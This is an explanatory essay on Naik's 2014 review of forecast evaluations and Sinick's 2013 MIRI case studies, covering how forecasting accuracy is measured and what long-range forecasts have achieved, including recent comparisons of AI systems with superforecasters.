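# "Some historical evaluations of forecasting" (2014) and Jonah Sinick's 2013 case studies for MIRI

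## The 2013 case studies, the 2014 post and the terms they use

*Some historical evaluations of forecasting* is a short review of research on how well people have predicted the future. Vipul Naik wrote it as part of contract work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, and posted it to the discussion site LessWrong on 7 May 2014. It opens with a notice that MIRI had not formally vetted the text. The review covers forecast evaluation, meaning studies that compare a recorded set of forecasts with what happened. MIRI had a practical reason to ask how far ahead people can forecast, because it wanted to influence events it expected to be at least a few decades away.

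Naik was the second person to work on this for MIRI. In June 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, had asked Jonah Sinick to look at historical attempts to foresee or steer distant events. Sinick discussed the problem with Naik within the first days and later recommended Naik to MIRI. According to Naik, in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*, Muehlhauser interviewed Naik in November 2013, and the contract ran from 15 January to August 2014. Sinick judged individual cases, while Naik reviewed studies in which other people had graded large numbers of forecasts.

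### Muehlhauser's question

Sinick's project began with an objection from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had asked how anyone should act on the thought that AI might be unfriendly to humans when so little was known about AI. Muehlhauser discussed this with Aaronson and learned that Aaronson's doubt was mostly about timing. Aaronson thought AI was probably several centuries away, and would have seen today's priorities differently if it had a significant chance of arriving within decades. Muehlhauser thought a harder version of the objection remained. If AI is fairly likely to arrive in the second half of this century, how could anybody know so far in advance what to do about it?

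The emails in Muehlhauser and Sinick's *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013) run from 15 June to 14 August. In the first, Muehlhauser restated the objection as a proposition, P, that it is "very hard to nudge specific distant events in a positive direction" by narrowly targeted action today. Such action might have no lasting effect, miss its target, or backfire. P mattered a good deal to MIRI because the mathematical research on "Friendly AI" associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky was a targeted action of this kind. If P is true, broad measures that would help with any future crisis, such as better decision-making institutions, might do more good. Muehlhauser asked Sinick to make the strongest possible case for P, and wanted historical evidence more than abstract argument.

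P is a claim about planning, which requires more than a correct forecast. The planner must also find an action that changes the outcome and be right about which change would be an improvement. In some of Sinick's cases, the forecast was correct but the planning failed at a later step.

### The cases

Sinick changed his view most often on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens on the consequences of unchecked growth in population and the economy. It sold 12 million copies, and many people remember it as a failed prophecy of doom. Sinick at first took roughly that view. On 17 June he wrote that the book seemed to assume that the need for resources would grow exponentially and the supply only linearly, without allowing for people to switch to substitutes as scarcity raised prices. Five days later he went through the authors'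 credentials. The oldest had been about 31, two had not finished their doctorates, and only Donella Meadows had a strong publication record. Sinick judged the project "a priori doomed to failure" and considered his investigation complete. He also drew a lesson against MIRI, whose own team was young and inexperienced.

Sinick had not yet read the book. Muehlhauser replied the same day that nobody could learn anything from the case without knowing whether the analysis had been wrong, and whether the authors had overlooked substitution or had reasons to discount it. By 7 July Sinick had read most of the book and reversed his judgement. He found that its central claim was conditional: if resource use keeps growing exponentially, society will probably collapse by 2100. The fourth chapter also discusses substitution at length. Sinick set out the reasoning in *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and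 surrounding material*. Even with unlimited resources, exponential growth in their use would cause exponential growth in pollution. The cost of removing each further share of pollution rises steeply as the remainder approaches zero, so cleanup might eventually fail to keep pace, and enough pollution could cause society to collapse. Sinick now thought the authors had been careful, and that both critics and admirers had misrepresented them.

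This rescued the authors' reputation but did not give MIRI a successful forecast, because a conditional claim about 2100 could not have succeeded or failed by 2013. Some defenders thought the evidence was already coming in. Graham Turner had argued in 2008 that the world's course since 1972 matched one of the book's scenarios of collapse. Naik had given Sinick a reason for caution about such matches in June. People build models to do well in the near term, so early success is easy to achieve, and a modeller may make safe claims about the next few decades and bold ones about the distant future. A model in which growth continues for decades and then collapses agrees, for all of those decades, with a model in which growth simply continues, so data from that period cannot show which is right. Naik thought it would be stronger evidence if a model's predictions got better over time.

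Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish chemist who worked out in 1896 how carbon dioxide warms the Earth, seemed a much better example of foresight. Sinick reported that Arrhenius's equation relating temperature to the concentration of carbon dioxide is still in use. But Arrhenius badly misjudged how fast people would burn fossil fuels. According to the reference entry *Svante Arrhenius is the First to Predict the Possibility of Man-Made Global Warming*, he estimated that significant warming would take about 3,000 years. He also expected warming to benefit humanity. Most people ignored him, and Sinick thought this was perhaps for the best, because if they had believed him and burned more coal for humanitarian reasons, they would have done harm. Arrhenius was right about the physics, which holds whatever people do, but wrong about human behaviour and human welfare, both of which a plan would have depended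 on. Sinick concluded that the case counted, on balance, against the usefulness of predicting the far future, though he found it striking that somebody had made a controversial claim about something many decades away and been correct.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener came closest to MIRI's own subject. In a 1960 paper, he warned that people might program machines in ways that led to destructive behaviour too fast for anyone to stop. Sinick found nothing in the paper specific enough to check. Wiener also expected automation to leave the average worker with nothing to sell that anyone would pay for, and to cause a slump beside which the 1930s "will seem a pleasant joke". He approached trade union leaders about this, including Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers, but did not get the coordinated response he wanted.

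In *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, Sinick compared Wiener's warning with the American record. Unemployment was around 6 percent when Wiener was writing and around 7 percent in later decades, compared with about 20 percent in the Great Depression. Sinick called the prediction naive, at least in hindsight. In his view, Wiener had relied on one argument that felt strong from the inside and had not asked why economists, who expect workers displaced by machines to move into other work, were unworried. In the political psychologist Philip Tetlock's terms, Wiener was a "hedgehog", someone who reasons from one big idea.

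Readers were not convinced, and their arguments were stronger than Sinick's. One proposed a different measure, the share of men in the labour force, which had fallen from 87.5 to about 70 percent since 1950. Sinick answered that longer schooling, longer lives and the entry of women into paid work could explain much of the fall, which is fair. A more damaging reply was that the prediction had not yet been tested, because Wiener was writing about machines that could do the work of an average human brain, and by 2013 machines had mostly replaced physical labour. A reader who went back to Wiener's writings also found no date in them. Sinick had inferred a short time scale from the fact that Wiener had approached the unions. If that inference is wrong, the forecast cannot be called late, and the worst one can say about Wiener on this evidence is that he gave no date.

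Sinick quickly set aside two other famous cases. In 1975 a team under Norman Rasmussen studied reactor safety for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and estimated one accident with core damage per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The Three Mile Island accident came in 1979, after about 500 years of reactor operation by the figure Sinick gives in *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one accident by then was about 2.5 percent, which looks bad for the estimate, although the team had not studied reactors of the Three Mile Island type. Sinick dropped the case for other reasons. Many people already worried about reactors, the question was highly technical, and the study's 21 volumes held so many small predictions that a later reader could always find a few that came true. The second case was the physicist Leo Szilard, who kept a patent on the nuclear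 chain reaction secret from the Nazis in the 1930s. Sinick thought this took little foresight, because anything that releases so much energy is obviously dangerous and the Nazis were already a threat, one Szilard himself had fled.

In other cases, causes and effects were hard to establish. China adopted its one-child policy around 1978, but Chinese fertility fell steeply throughout the decade, from 5.9 children per woman in 1970 to 2.63 in 1980, and Sinick could not determine whether the policy had done more good than harm. The economist Lant Pritchett credited India's quick recovery from its 1991 crisis to a think tank that the Ford Foundation had set up there ten years earlier. If true, this would be the best counterexample to P on the list. Sinick wrote to Pritchett and another researcher but found no source that could confirm it.

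### What the method could and could not deliver

Sinick had announced the project in a LessWrong post, also titled *Can we know what to do about AI?*, which listed eleven cases and asked for suggestions. A reader objected that many of the cases were famous because someone had been prescient or had made a difference, so the ratio of successes to failures among them meant almost nothing. The objection is sound, and the emails strengthen it. Arrhenius, Rasmussen and Szilard had all been picked as successes, for a draft paragraph in which Muehlhauser and a co-author, Anna Salamon, collected examples of people reasoning usefully about the future. All three looked weaker once Sinick examined them, which is some evidence of how such lists are made but little evidence of how often long-range forecasts succeed.

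The project never set out to count successes, so this flaw did not necessarily ruin it. But without a count, its conclusions depended on how one person, who already knew the outcomes, read each story. Reading *The Limits to Growth* led Sinick to reverse an earlier judgment of the book within fifteen days. Sinick had no scoring rule that could have limited the effect of a mistaken first impression. The Wiener case had a similar problem. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?*, the September 2013 summary of the project, included Sinick's remark that Wiener did not seem to have changed his mind much as evidence came in. When a reader asked what that evidence was, Sinick no longer remembered, and conceded that the remark probably came from a general expectation that people seldom seek out other views, rather than from anything learned about Wiener.

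Another commenter raised a further difficulty with warnings. If people heed a warning and avoid the danger, the prediction turns out false because the warning worked. MIRI cared about such cases, but a tally of hits and misses would count them as failures.

One commenter also suggested choosing cases more systematically, by fixing a domain in advance and studying every long-term prediction in it, for instance the first hundred studies that a database search returns. Forecast evaluations do something similar, but Sinick had not got that far. He had read Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*, a popular book on prediction, and knew Tetlock's results through it. Muehlhauser had recommended Tetlock's own *Expert Political Judgment*, the best-known attempt to grade experts' predictions, but Sinick's last email lists it as unread. MIRI published after only a few cases to get feedback, and said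 it could not yet draw confident conclusions about its core questions.

### How Naik sorted the evaluations

Naik's post addresses a narrower question than P. It covers whether people foresee well, but not whether they can act on what they foresee. This narrower scope means it can draw on thousands of forecasts that people wrote down before the outcome was known.

Naik first distinguished three ways such records come about. Researchers may collect forecasts to test them, as in a competition. Forecasts may also be implicit in a market price or some other indicator, since what traders will pay today depends on what they expect. Or an organisation may gather forecasts for its own use, in which case the grading comes later and is incidental. The origin of a record affects how far to trust the result, because an experimenter can demand answers precise enough to score, whereas people writing a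 planning document had other aims. Muehlhauser returned to this difficulty years later in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a study for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy. He pointed out that vague wording can make a forecast impossible to judge and that the problem is often worse at long range.

Evaluators can grade forecasts on accuracy or skill. Accuracy is how close a forecast is to the outcome. Accuracy alone can mislead, because some things are easy to predict. Someone who forecasts a dry day every day in a desert will nearly always be right. Evaluators therefore compare forecasts with a baseline, a simple rule such as random guessing or "no change", and credit a forecaster with skill only for beating it.

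How hard the baseline is to beat depends on the horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Naik's *Different time horizons for forecasting* gives weather as an example. Up to about five days ahead, computer models do somewhat better than predicting that the weather will stay as it is or that it will match the seasonal average. Between five and ten days, the models keep a small advantage over the seasonal average. Beyond ten days, the average is generally more accurate, because small errors in the models' starting measurements grow over time. "Long-range" here means a horizon of ten years or more, as it does in Muehlhauser's later title. Naik doubted that anyone could grade most forecasts of the distant future, because they tend to describe what the world might look like without saying when.

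Efficiency, or rationality, is the degree to which a forecast uses the information available when the forecaster made it. An efficient forecast can still be badly wrong if the decisive facts were unavailable at the time. Bias, a systematic error in one direction, is the easiest inefficiency to detect. Suppose an economist forecasts growth of 2, 3 and 4 percent in three successive years, and the economy grows by 1, 2 and 3 percent. Every forecast is one percentage point too high. An economist who had noticed this habit could have removed the error by subtracting one point from each forecast, without knowing anything more about the economy.

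Naik mentions a general version of this repair, Theil's correction. The evaluator takes past forecasts and outcomes and finds the straight line that fits them best:

outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast

In the example *a* is −1 and *b* is 1. The line can also show an error that a check for bias would miss. If forecasts of 0, 2 and 4 percent are followed by outcomes of 1, 2 and 3 percent, the errors average to zero, but the forecaster exaggerates every swing. Here *a* is 1 and *b* is one half, and applying the line again removes all the error, though real data never fit this neatly. A correction that fits past data perfectly may also fail on the next forecast, so a fair test is whether it improves forecasts of outcomes that weren't used to fit it.

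No test of this kind can prove that a forecast is efficient, so "efficient" in this literature means that the forecasts have passed the tests researchers thought to run. When Naik wrote in *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting* that average forecasts for the American economy were not notably inefficient, a reader asked how anyone could know that economists had used all the available information. Naik answered that nobody can show it conclusively, and that researchers can only rule out particular kinds of inefficiency.

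The last thing to grade is utility, which is how much more a correct forecast is worth than an incorrect one. More accurate forecasts are not always more useful. Another reader of the same post complained that economic forecasts do well except when a shock arrives, which is like predicting the weather except for typhoons and floods. Others replied that it is still useful to know whether to expect rain. Both points are right, and how much the missed typhoon matters depends on what the forecast is for. Good results in ordinary years are little help to someone planning for a single event of enormous consequence.

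Finally, Naik separated evaluations by what they evaluate. Some researchers study forecasters, treating the method as a black box and asking which people or institutions had the incentives and information to do well. Others study methods, most cleanly by giving several computer programs the same series of past figures and checking which best predicts figures they have not seen. Naik classified the post's four bodies of evidence as follows.

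| Forecasts | Why someone collected them | What evaluators graded | Object of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makridakis Competitions, contests between ways of extending a series of figures | To test forecasting | Mainly accuracy | Methods |
| Surveys of economists about growth, inflation and similar figures | For use | Accuracy and efficiency | Forecasters |
| Tetlock's study of political experts | To test forecasting | Accuracy, with simple algorithms as the baseline | Forecasters, and their styles of thinking |
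| The Tauri Group's report on old technology forecasts | For use | Accuracy and bias | Methods, and the kinds of thing forecast |

The table has no row for market prices, although Naik lists them as a source of forecasts. Most of the forecast horizons are also shorter than MIRI needed. For example, Consensus Forecasts, a monthly survey of economists, extends 24 months ahead, whereas Muehlhauser had asked about decades.

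## Forecasts collected in order to be tested

### Contests between statistical methods

In the Makridakis competitions, teams led by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis tested methods on series such as a company's monthly sales or a country's yearly output, holding back the later figures. They used 1,001 series in 1982, 29 in 1993 and 3,003 in 2000. The 1993 competition ran in real time, so nobody could have known the answers, and it compared five human forecasters with eleven automatic methods.

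*Some historical evaluations of forecasting* lists four conclusions that, according to the organisers, held all three times. One was that statistically complex methods are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones. This is probably because a method with many adjustable parameters can fit chance patterns in past data and then project them into the future.

The ranking of the methods also depended on how the organisers measured error. Suppose method A's errors on four forecasts are 1, 1, 1 and 9, and method B's are all 4. A has the smaller average error, 3 against 4. But if the organisers square the errors before averaging, which penalises large misses more heavily, B has the smaller average, 16 against 21.

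Combinations of methods did better, on average, than the methods that went into them. If one method predicts 90 and another 120, and the true value is 100, the average forecast is 105. It misses by 5, while the separate forecasts miss by 10 and 20, because errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel. If the forecasts had been 110 and 120, the average would have missed by 15, which is worse than the better of the two. But an average can never miss by more than its ingredients do on average. For forecasts *f*₁ and *f*₂ and a true value *x*:

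|(*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 − *x*| ≤ (|*f*₁ − *x*| + |*f*₂ − *x*|)/2

Anyone who can't tell beforehand which method will be more accurate therefore has good reason to combine them. The remaining conclusion was that accuracy depends on the forecast horizon, so a method's record one month ahead may not predict its record a year ahead well.

Only one researcher entered neural networks in the 2000 competition, with poor results. Others didn't try because the methods needed so much computation. In a separate contest begun in 2005, the best neural networks roughly matched the best known methods but needed far more computation, and many other neural networks did worse than simple methods. Naik thought it "quite possible" that neural networks would win if somebody reran the competition a few years later.

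The fourth competition, M4, had mixed results for machine learning. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest of 61 methods on 100,000 time series. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, none of the six entries that relied purely on machine learning beat a simple combination of statistical methods, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted "no change" forecast. The biggest surprise, according to a summary of the M4 findings, was a hybrid of statistical and machine-learning techniques, whose average percentage error was almost 10 percent lower than the simple combination's. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical approaches. Machine learning won M5, held in 2020 on Walmart sales data, though most of the leading entries used decision trees rather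 than neural networks.

So the advice to combine forecasts has held up better than the advice to keep methods simple. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, drew the same contrast after the M4 contest, when sophisticated methods first gave a significant edge. Both lessons come from contests that had enough series for luck to average out and covered quantities people had already measured many times, and neither condition holds for an event that has never happened.

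### Experts against chance and extrapolation

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. Most questions concerned the politics, economies and defence policies of some 60 countries, and typically offered three possible futures. An expert might be asked how likely a country's growth was to speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Because the options covered every possibility without overlapping, Tetlock knew how well random guessing would do. Each expert answered for two countries within their field and two outside it, so the same people also supplied the non-expert forecasts.

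In the summary that Naik copied into the post, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple algorithms that predicted more of the same. The summary comes from an article by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, and compares the experts to a dart-throwing chimpanzee. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. They deny that the book showed the experts to be no better than the chimp, although Tetlock's own use of that comparison contributed to the exaggeration.

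The averages hid a difference between forecasters with two styles of thinking, which Tetlock measured with a questionnaire. Hedgehogs, who rely on one idea or source, did worse than random guessing. Foxes, who draw on many, beat it, and sometimes narrowly beat the extrapolation algorithms too. Hedgehogs were much more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible, while foxes said "maybe" more often. Calling an outcome certain or impossible hurts a forecaster's score badly when it turns out wrong. The forecasters already had these habits, so the correlation doesn't show that hedgehogs would forecast better if they started talking like foxes.

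### Does accuracy fall to chance after five years?

Tetlock scored two separate skills. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which events occur. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. To calculate the scores, an evaluator groups together all the forecasts that stated the same probability, finds how often the events in each group occurred, and averages over all forecasts:

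calibration score = average of (stated probability − frequency in the group)²

discrimination score = average of (frequency in the group − overall frequency)²

A low calibration score is good, and so is a high discrimination score. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days. A forecaster who says "30 percent" every day has a perfect calibration score of 0, but also a discrimination score of 0, because the forecasts never separate wet days from dry ones. Another forecaster says "10 percent" on half the days and "50 percent" on the rest, and it rains on 10 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second. Calibration is again perfect, but discrimination is .04, because each group's frequency differs from the overall frequency of 0.3 by 0.2, and 0.2 squared is .04.

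Muehlhauser's study for Open Philanthropy reproduces Tetlock's scores by forecast horizon. The square root of a calibration score gives the typical gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Tetlock interprets a discrimination score of .01 as meaning that the forecasts captured about 6 percent of the variation in outcomes.

| Forecasts | Calibration score | Typical gap | Discrimination score | Variation captured |
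|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | .023 | 15 points | .027 | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | .026 | 16 points | .021 | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | .024 | 15 points | .023 | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | .020 | 14 points | .021 | 13% |

Expert accuracy in the book declined toward chance at the longer horizon but did not reach it. A forecaster with no ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones would have a discrimination score of zero, and the experts kept more than three quarters of the little discrimination they had. Their typical calibration gap grew by about one percentage point. They did lose their advantage in discrimination over people forecasting outside their field, who were also slightly better calibrated. People often cite the book as evidence that expert accuracy falls to chance after about five years, and Tetlock encouraged this by writing in 2015 that accuracy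 "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser had expected a much larger drop when he first heard the claim.

The scores are even weaker evidence about accuracy over ten years. "Short-term" meant one or two years and "long-term" usually meant three to five, though it included a few ten-year forecasts that had come due by the time Tetlock wrote. Comparing two time ranges so close together can't establish how accuracy declines over decades.

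### The Good Judgment Project and its AI successors

Tetlock's next study had even shorter horizons. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group put probabilities on hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online and gave some of them, chosen at random, about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. It combined the volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the result closer to 0 or 100 percent. Each year it put the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams for the next year.

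The tournament used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project beat the control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, which apparently means its Brier score was that much lower. The training improved scores by 6 to 11 percent. Because it was randomly assigned, this is better evidence of cause and effect than anything in the comparison of hedgehogs and foxes. About 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, far too many for luck alone to explain.

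While the tournament was still running, Naik credited the project's success to aggregation and to fox-like thinking, reasoning that people who search the internet without much prior knowledge resemble foxes. Later results supported the first explanation more clearly than the second. The best forecasters did think more open-mindedly, but they also knew more about politics than the other volunteers, who were themselves well above average.

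Most of the questions had horizons of one to six months. By a measure that Muehlhauser reproduces from the project's unpublished report, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance at landing on the right side of 50 percent about 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters were well above chance at that point, and about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly at longer horizons, but the chart he reproduces covers only one year, so it can't show how accurate forecasts are ten years out.

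AI systems have reached about the same level as superforecasters. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems about events that have not yet happened and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters. Some questions come from data such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model's Brier score at 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected parity for late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had reached that level by July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

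Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the comparison. *Not So Fast* pointed out that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although much of their skill comes from teamwork and updating. Good Judgment also suspected the AI systems of copying market prices, because one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no entrant had reliably beaten the price it was given. The same was true of the superforecasters, so on market questions the benchmark may be comparing two groups whose forecasts both add little to the market's.

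The objection about old human scores is now much weaker. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests in which professionals and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best AI systems trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the team trailed by 0.26 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

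These contests use short-term questions, mostly about whether something will happen rather than what would follow if somebody acted. Sinick's cases showed that planners need answers to the second, conditional kind. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

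### The questions that came due in 2022

Tetlock had also asked some people to look much further ahead. In 1988 and 1997, 47 forecasters judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change. Tetlock had not expected to find any skill at 25 years, so these questions were a minor part of his work. The last forecasts could not be checked until 2022.

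Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasts with two baselines. One predicted no change anywhere. The other gave every country the same probability, set equal to the share of cases in which change did occur, a figure nobody could have known at the time. These are the 25-year Brier scores:

| Topic | No change | True average rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | .12 | .10 | .08 | .05 |
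| Borders | .23 | .17 | .15 | .15 |

Both groups' 25-year forecasts beat the two baselines on each topic, which is hard to reconcile with the view that forecasting beyond five years is hopeless. On nuclear weapons, the specialists gave an average probability of 72 percent to cases where a country later declared itself a nuclear power and 9 percent to the rest.

A follow-up by the same team, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measured discrimination differently, as the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5. On nuclear weapons, specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, and non-specialists' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from about 0.86 to 0.75, and specialist knowledge made no significant difference. The team favours the political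 scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that a country needs certain identifiable things to build a bomb, which a specialist can check for, whereas borders change for reasons that vary from place to place.

The nuclear result rests on very few events. Of the countries on the list, only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and the last two count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years. India had exploded a device in 1974, and the other two were already under suspicion. Neither baseline distinguishes between countries, so anyone who followed the news about weapons programmes had an advantage over both. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a "sporting chance", and only 15 of the 47 forecasters were nuclear specialists. The specialists also gave Iran an average 25-year probability of 52 percent. Counting Iran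 as a nuclear power would not have removed their advantage, but a score can depend heavily on how a near miss is counted.

With 21 candidates in each year, forecasters could show that they could tell likelier cases from less likely ones. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which nobody had done since 1945. That question allowed no such comparison. The nuclear specialists put the chance at 5 percent within 10 years and 11 percent within 25, while the others said 13 and 18 percent. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if one had occurred before 2007, and a single run of history cannot show whose probability was closer to the real risk. A good record on the list of suspect countries is some reason to trust the specialists on war, but it is indirect evidence, and it would be weaker still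 for a technology that does not yet exist.

The group also gave probabilities for 50 and 100 years. The last of these forecasts runs to 2097, but they can already be checked for consistency. If the risk stays constant at *p* per decade, the chance of at least one attack in a century is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The specialists' 5 percent per decade implies 40 percent, which matches their average answer for the century. The others' 13 percent implies 75 percent, but they answered 42 percent. Group averages need not follow this formula exactly, and the others may have expected the risk to decline.

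## Forecasts made for use and graded afterwards

### Surveys of economists

Businesses and governments want figures for next year's growth and inflation, so several organisations regularly survey economists and publish the average answer, known as the consensus forecast. The oldest survey in Naik's April 2014 review, *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting*, is the American Livingston Survey, which began in 1946 and mostly asks about the next six and twelve months. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968, looks six quarters ahead and asks a few longer-range questions. Blue Chip Economic Indicators has polled more than 50 forecasters every month since 1976. Consensus Forecasts, a monthly survey that began in 1989, looks 24 months ahead and covers 85 countries.

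Research from the 1970s and early 1980s found these forecasts inaccurate and biased, but it often relied on little data. McNees's 1978 study, for example, used the forecasts of three people. Results improved once researchers used larger surveys. Swidler and Ketchler (1990) found Blue Chip's consensus for the American economy unbiased and efficient. Batchelor (2001) found Consensus Forecasts more accurate than the forecasts of the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, and adding information from those two organizations did not make them more accurate. But Ager, Kappler and Osterloh (2009) found that the consensus was consistently biased for some of the countries they studied, and that forecasts of output used the available information less efficiently than forecasts of inflation.

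A consensus forecast can be unbiased even when individual forecasters are biased. Batchelor and Dua found this in the Blue Chip survey in 1991, and Laster, Bennett and Geoum argued in 1999 that the individual biases could be rational, because a forecaster may gain more from standing out than from being right on average. Suppose growth has an 80 percent chance of being 2 percent and a 20 percent chance of being 4 percent, and that everyone who gets it right shares the credit equally. If nine out of ten forecasters say 2, the tenth can join them and get a tenth of the credit four years in five, an average of 8 percent. Saying 4 instead gets all the credit one year in five, an average of 20 percent. A second forecaster also gains by switching to 4, after which all ten average 10 percent and nobody gains by switching again. The average forecast is then 2.4 percent, which matches average growth,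 although none of the ten predicts 2.4.

This shows how bias could benefit a forecaster, but there is less evidence that such incentives explain what economists do. Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) tested a related theory, that weaker forecasters imitate the habits of able ones, and found that forecasters' biases looked more like the habits of inaccurate forecasters. Batchelor (2007) found that some forecasters were persistently optimistic and others persistently pessimistic, which existing theories of rational bias did not predict. In the example above, too, no forecaster has a reason to be the optimist every year. Ordinary misjudgement may explain much of the bias.

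Naik blamed the consensus forecasts' misses in well-understood economies mostly on shocks and on faulty or incomplete data. One reader compared this to predicting the weather except for typhoons, and another agreed, adding that anyone relying on the forecasts must expect their rare failures to be massive. Naik accepted that missing shocks was a flaw, but replied that if a few shocks cause most of the error, the implications differ from those of being wrong in many small ways. That is a reasonable defence of the economists' competence.

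The surveys also provide little evidence about horizons beyond two years. Lunsford and West (2021) tested statistical models over longer horizons in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*. They used historical data from many countries to make forecasts up to 50 years ahead, as if from past dates. Each model gave a range that should contain the outcome 68 percent of the time. In the median country, several models' ranges contained the outcome about that often for inflation, growth in output per person and growth in labour productivity. This is good calibration at a very long horizon, but a well-calibrated range can still be too wide to help with a decision.

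### The Tauri Group's technology forecasts

Only one of Naik's four bodies of evidence is about technology. The US Defense Department's research office wanted a record of past performance to compare new forecasting methods against. The Tauri Group, an analytics firm later renamed Bryce, supplied one in August 2012, in a report written by Carie Mullins. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes how the team built its sample. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, which came from government, industry, universities and other public sources. They judged 2,092 of the forecasts specific and complete enough to assess, then looked for evidence of whether and when each predicted event had happened. They found enough evidence for 1,055.

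Naik's post gives only the figure of 2,092, so the graded sample looks about twice as large as it was. The forecasts the team couldn't grade may also have differed from the rest, because somebody usually records when a technology arrives, while it is harder to document that something obscure never appeared. In that case, the graded forecasts would include too many successes.

*Some historical evaluations of forecasting* takes the findings from the report's summary, and they were moderately encouraging. Six of eight forecasting methods beat random guessing by more than luck could easily explain. The other two also scored above chance, but not by a convincing margin. These were qualitative trend analysis, which describes the direction of change without fitting figures to it, and "gaming and scenarios", which works through imagined situations. Forecasts based on numeric trends succeeded more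 often than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than medium- and long-range ones. Predicted dates were more often too late than too early. The team also tried and failed to build a model to predict which forecasts would be accurate.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) presents the same team's earlier and smaller study of 310 verified forecasts, so it is not a later confirmation of the report. The team examined nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method and subject, and found that only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts' forecasts were the most accurate about whether something would happen, while quantitative forecasts were the most accurate about when. Early and late errors balanced in this sample, and the tendency towards late dates appeared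 only when the team enlarged it.

Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, and Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had found a similar pattern in the 1967 forecasts of the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Judges considered fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communication.

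### Muehlhauser's objections and the 2018 follow-up

Muehlhauser's 2019 essay for Open Philanthropy is the most serious challenge to this evidence. He looked for studies of long-range forecasts that he could learn from, and concluded that the old forecasts were mostly unsuitable. Some are precise, such as a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, but others are ambiguous. A 1964 report predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but the researchers who checked it had to do some guessing because their two sources had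 no figures for exactly that year.

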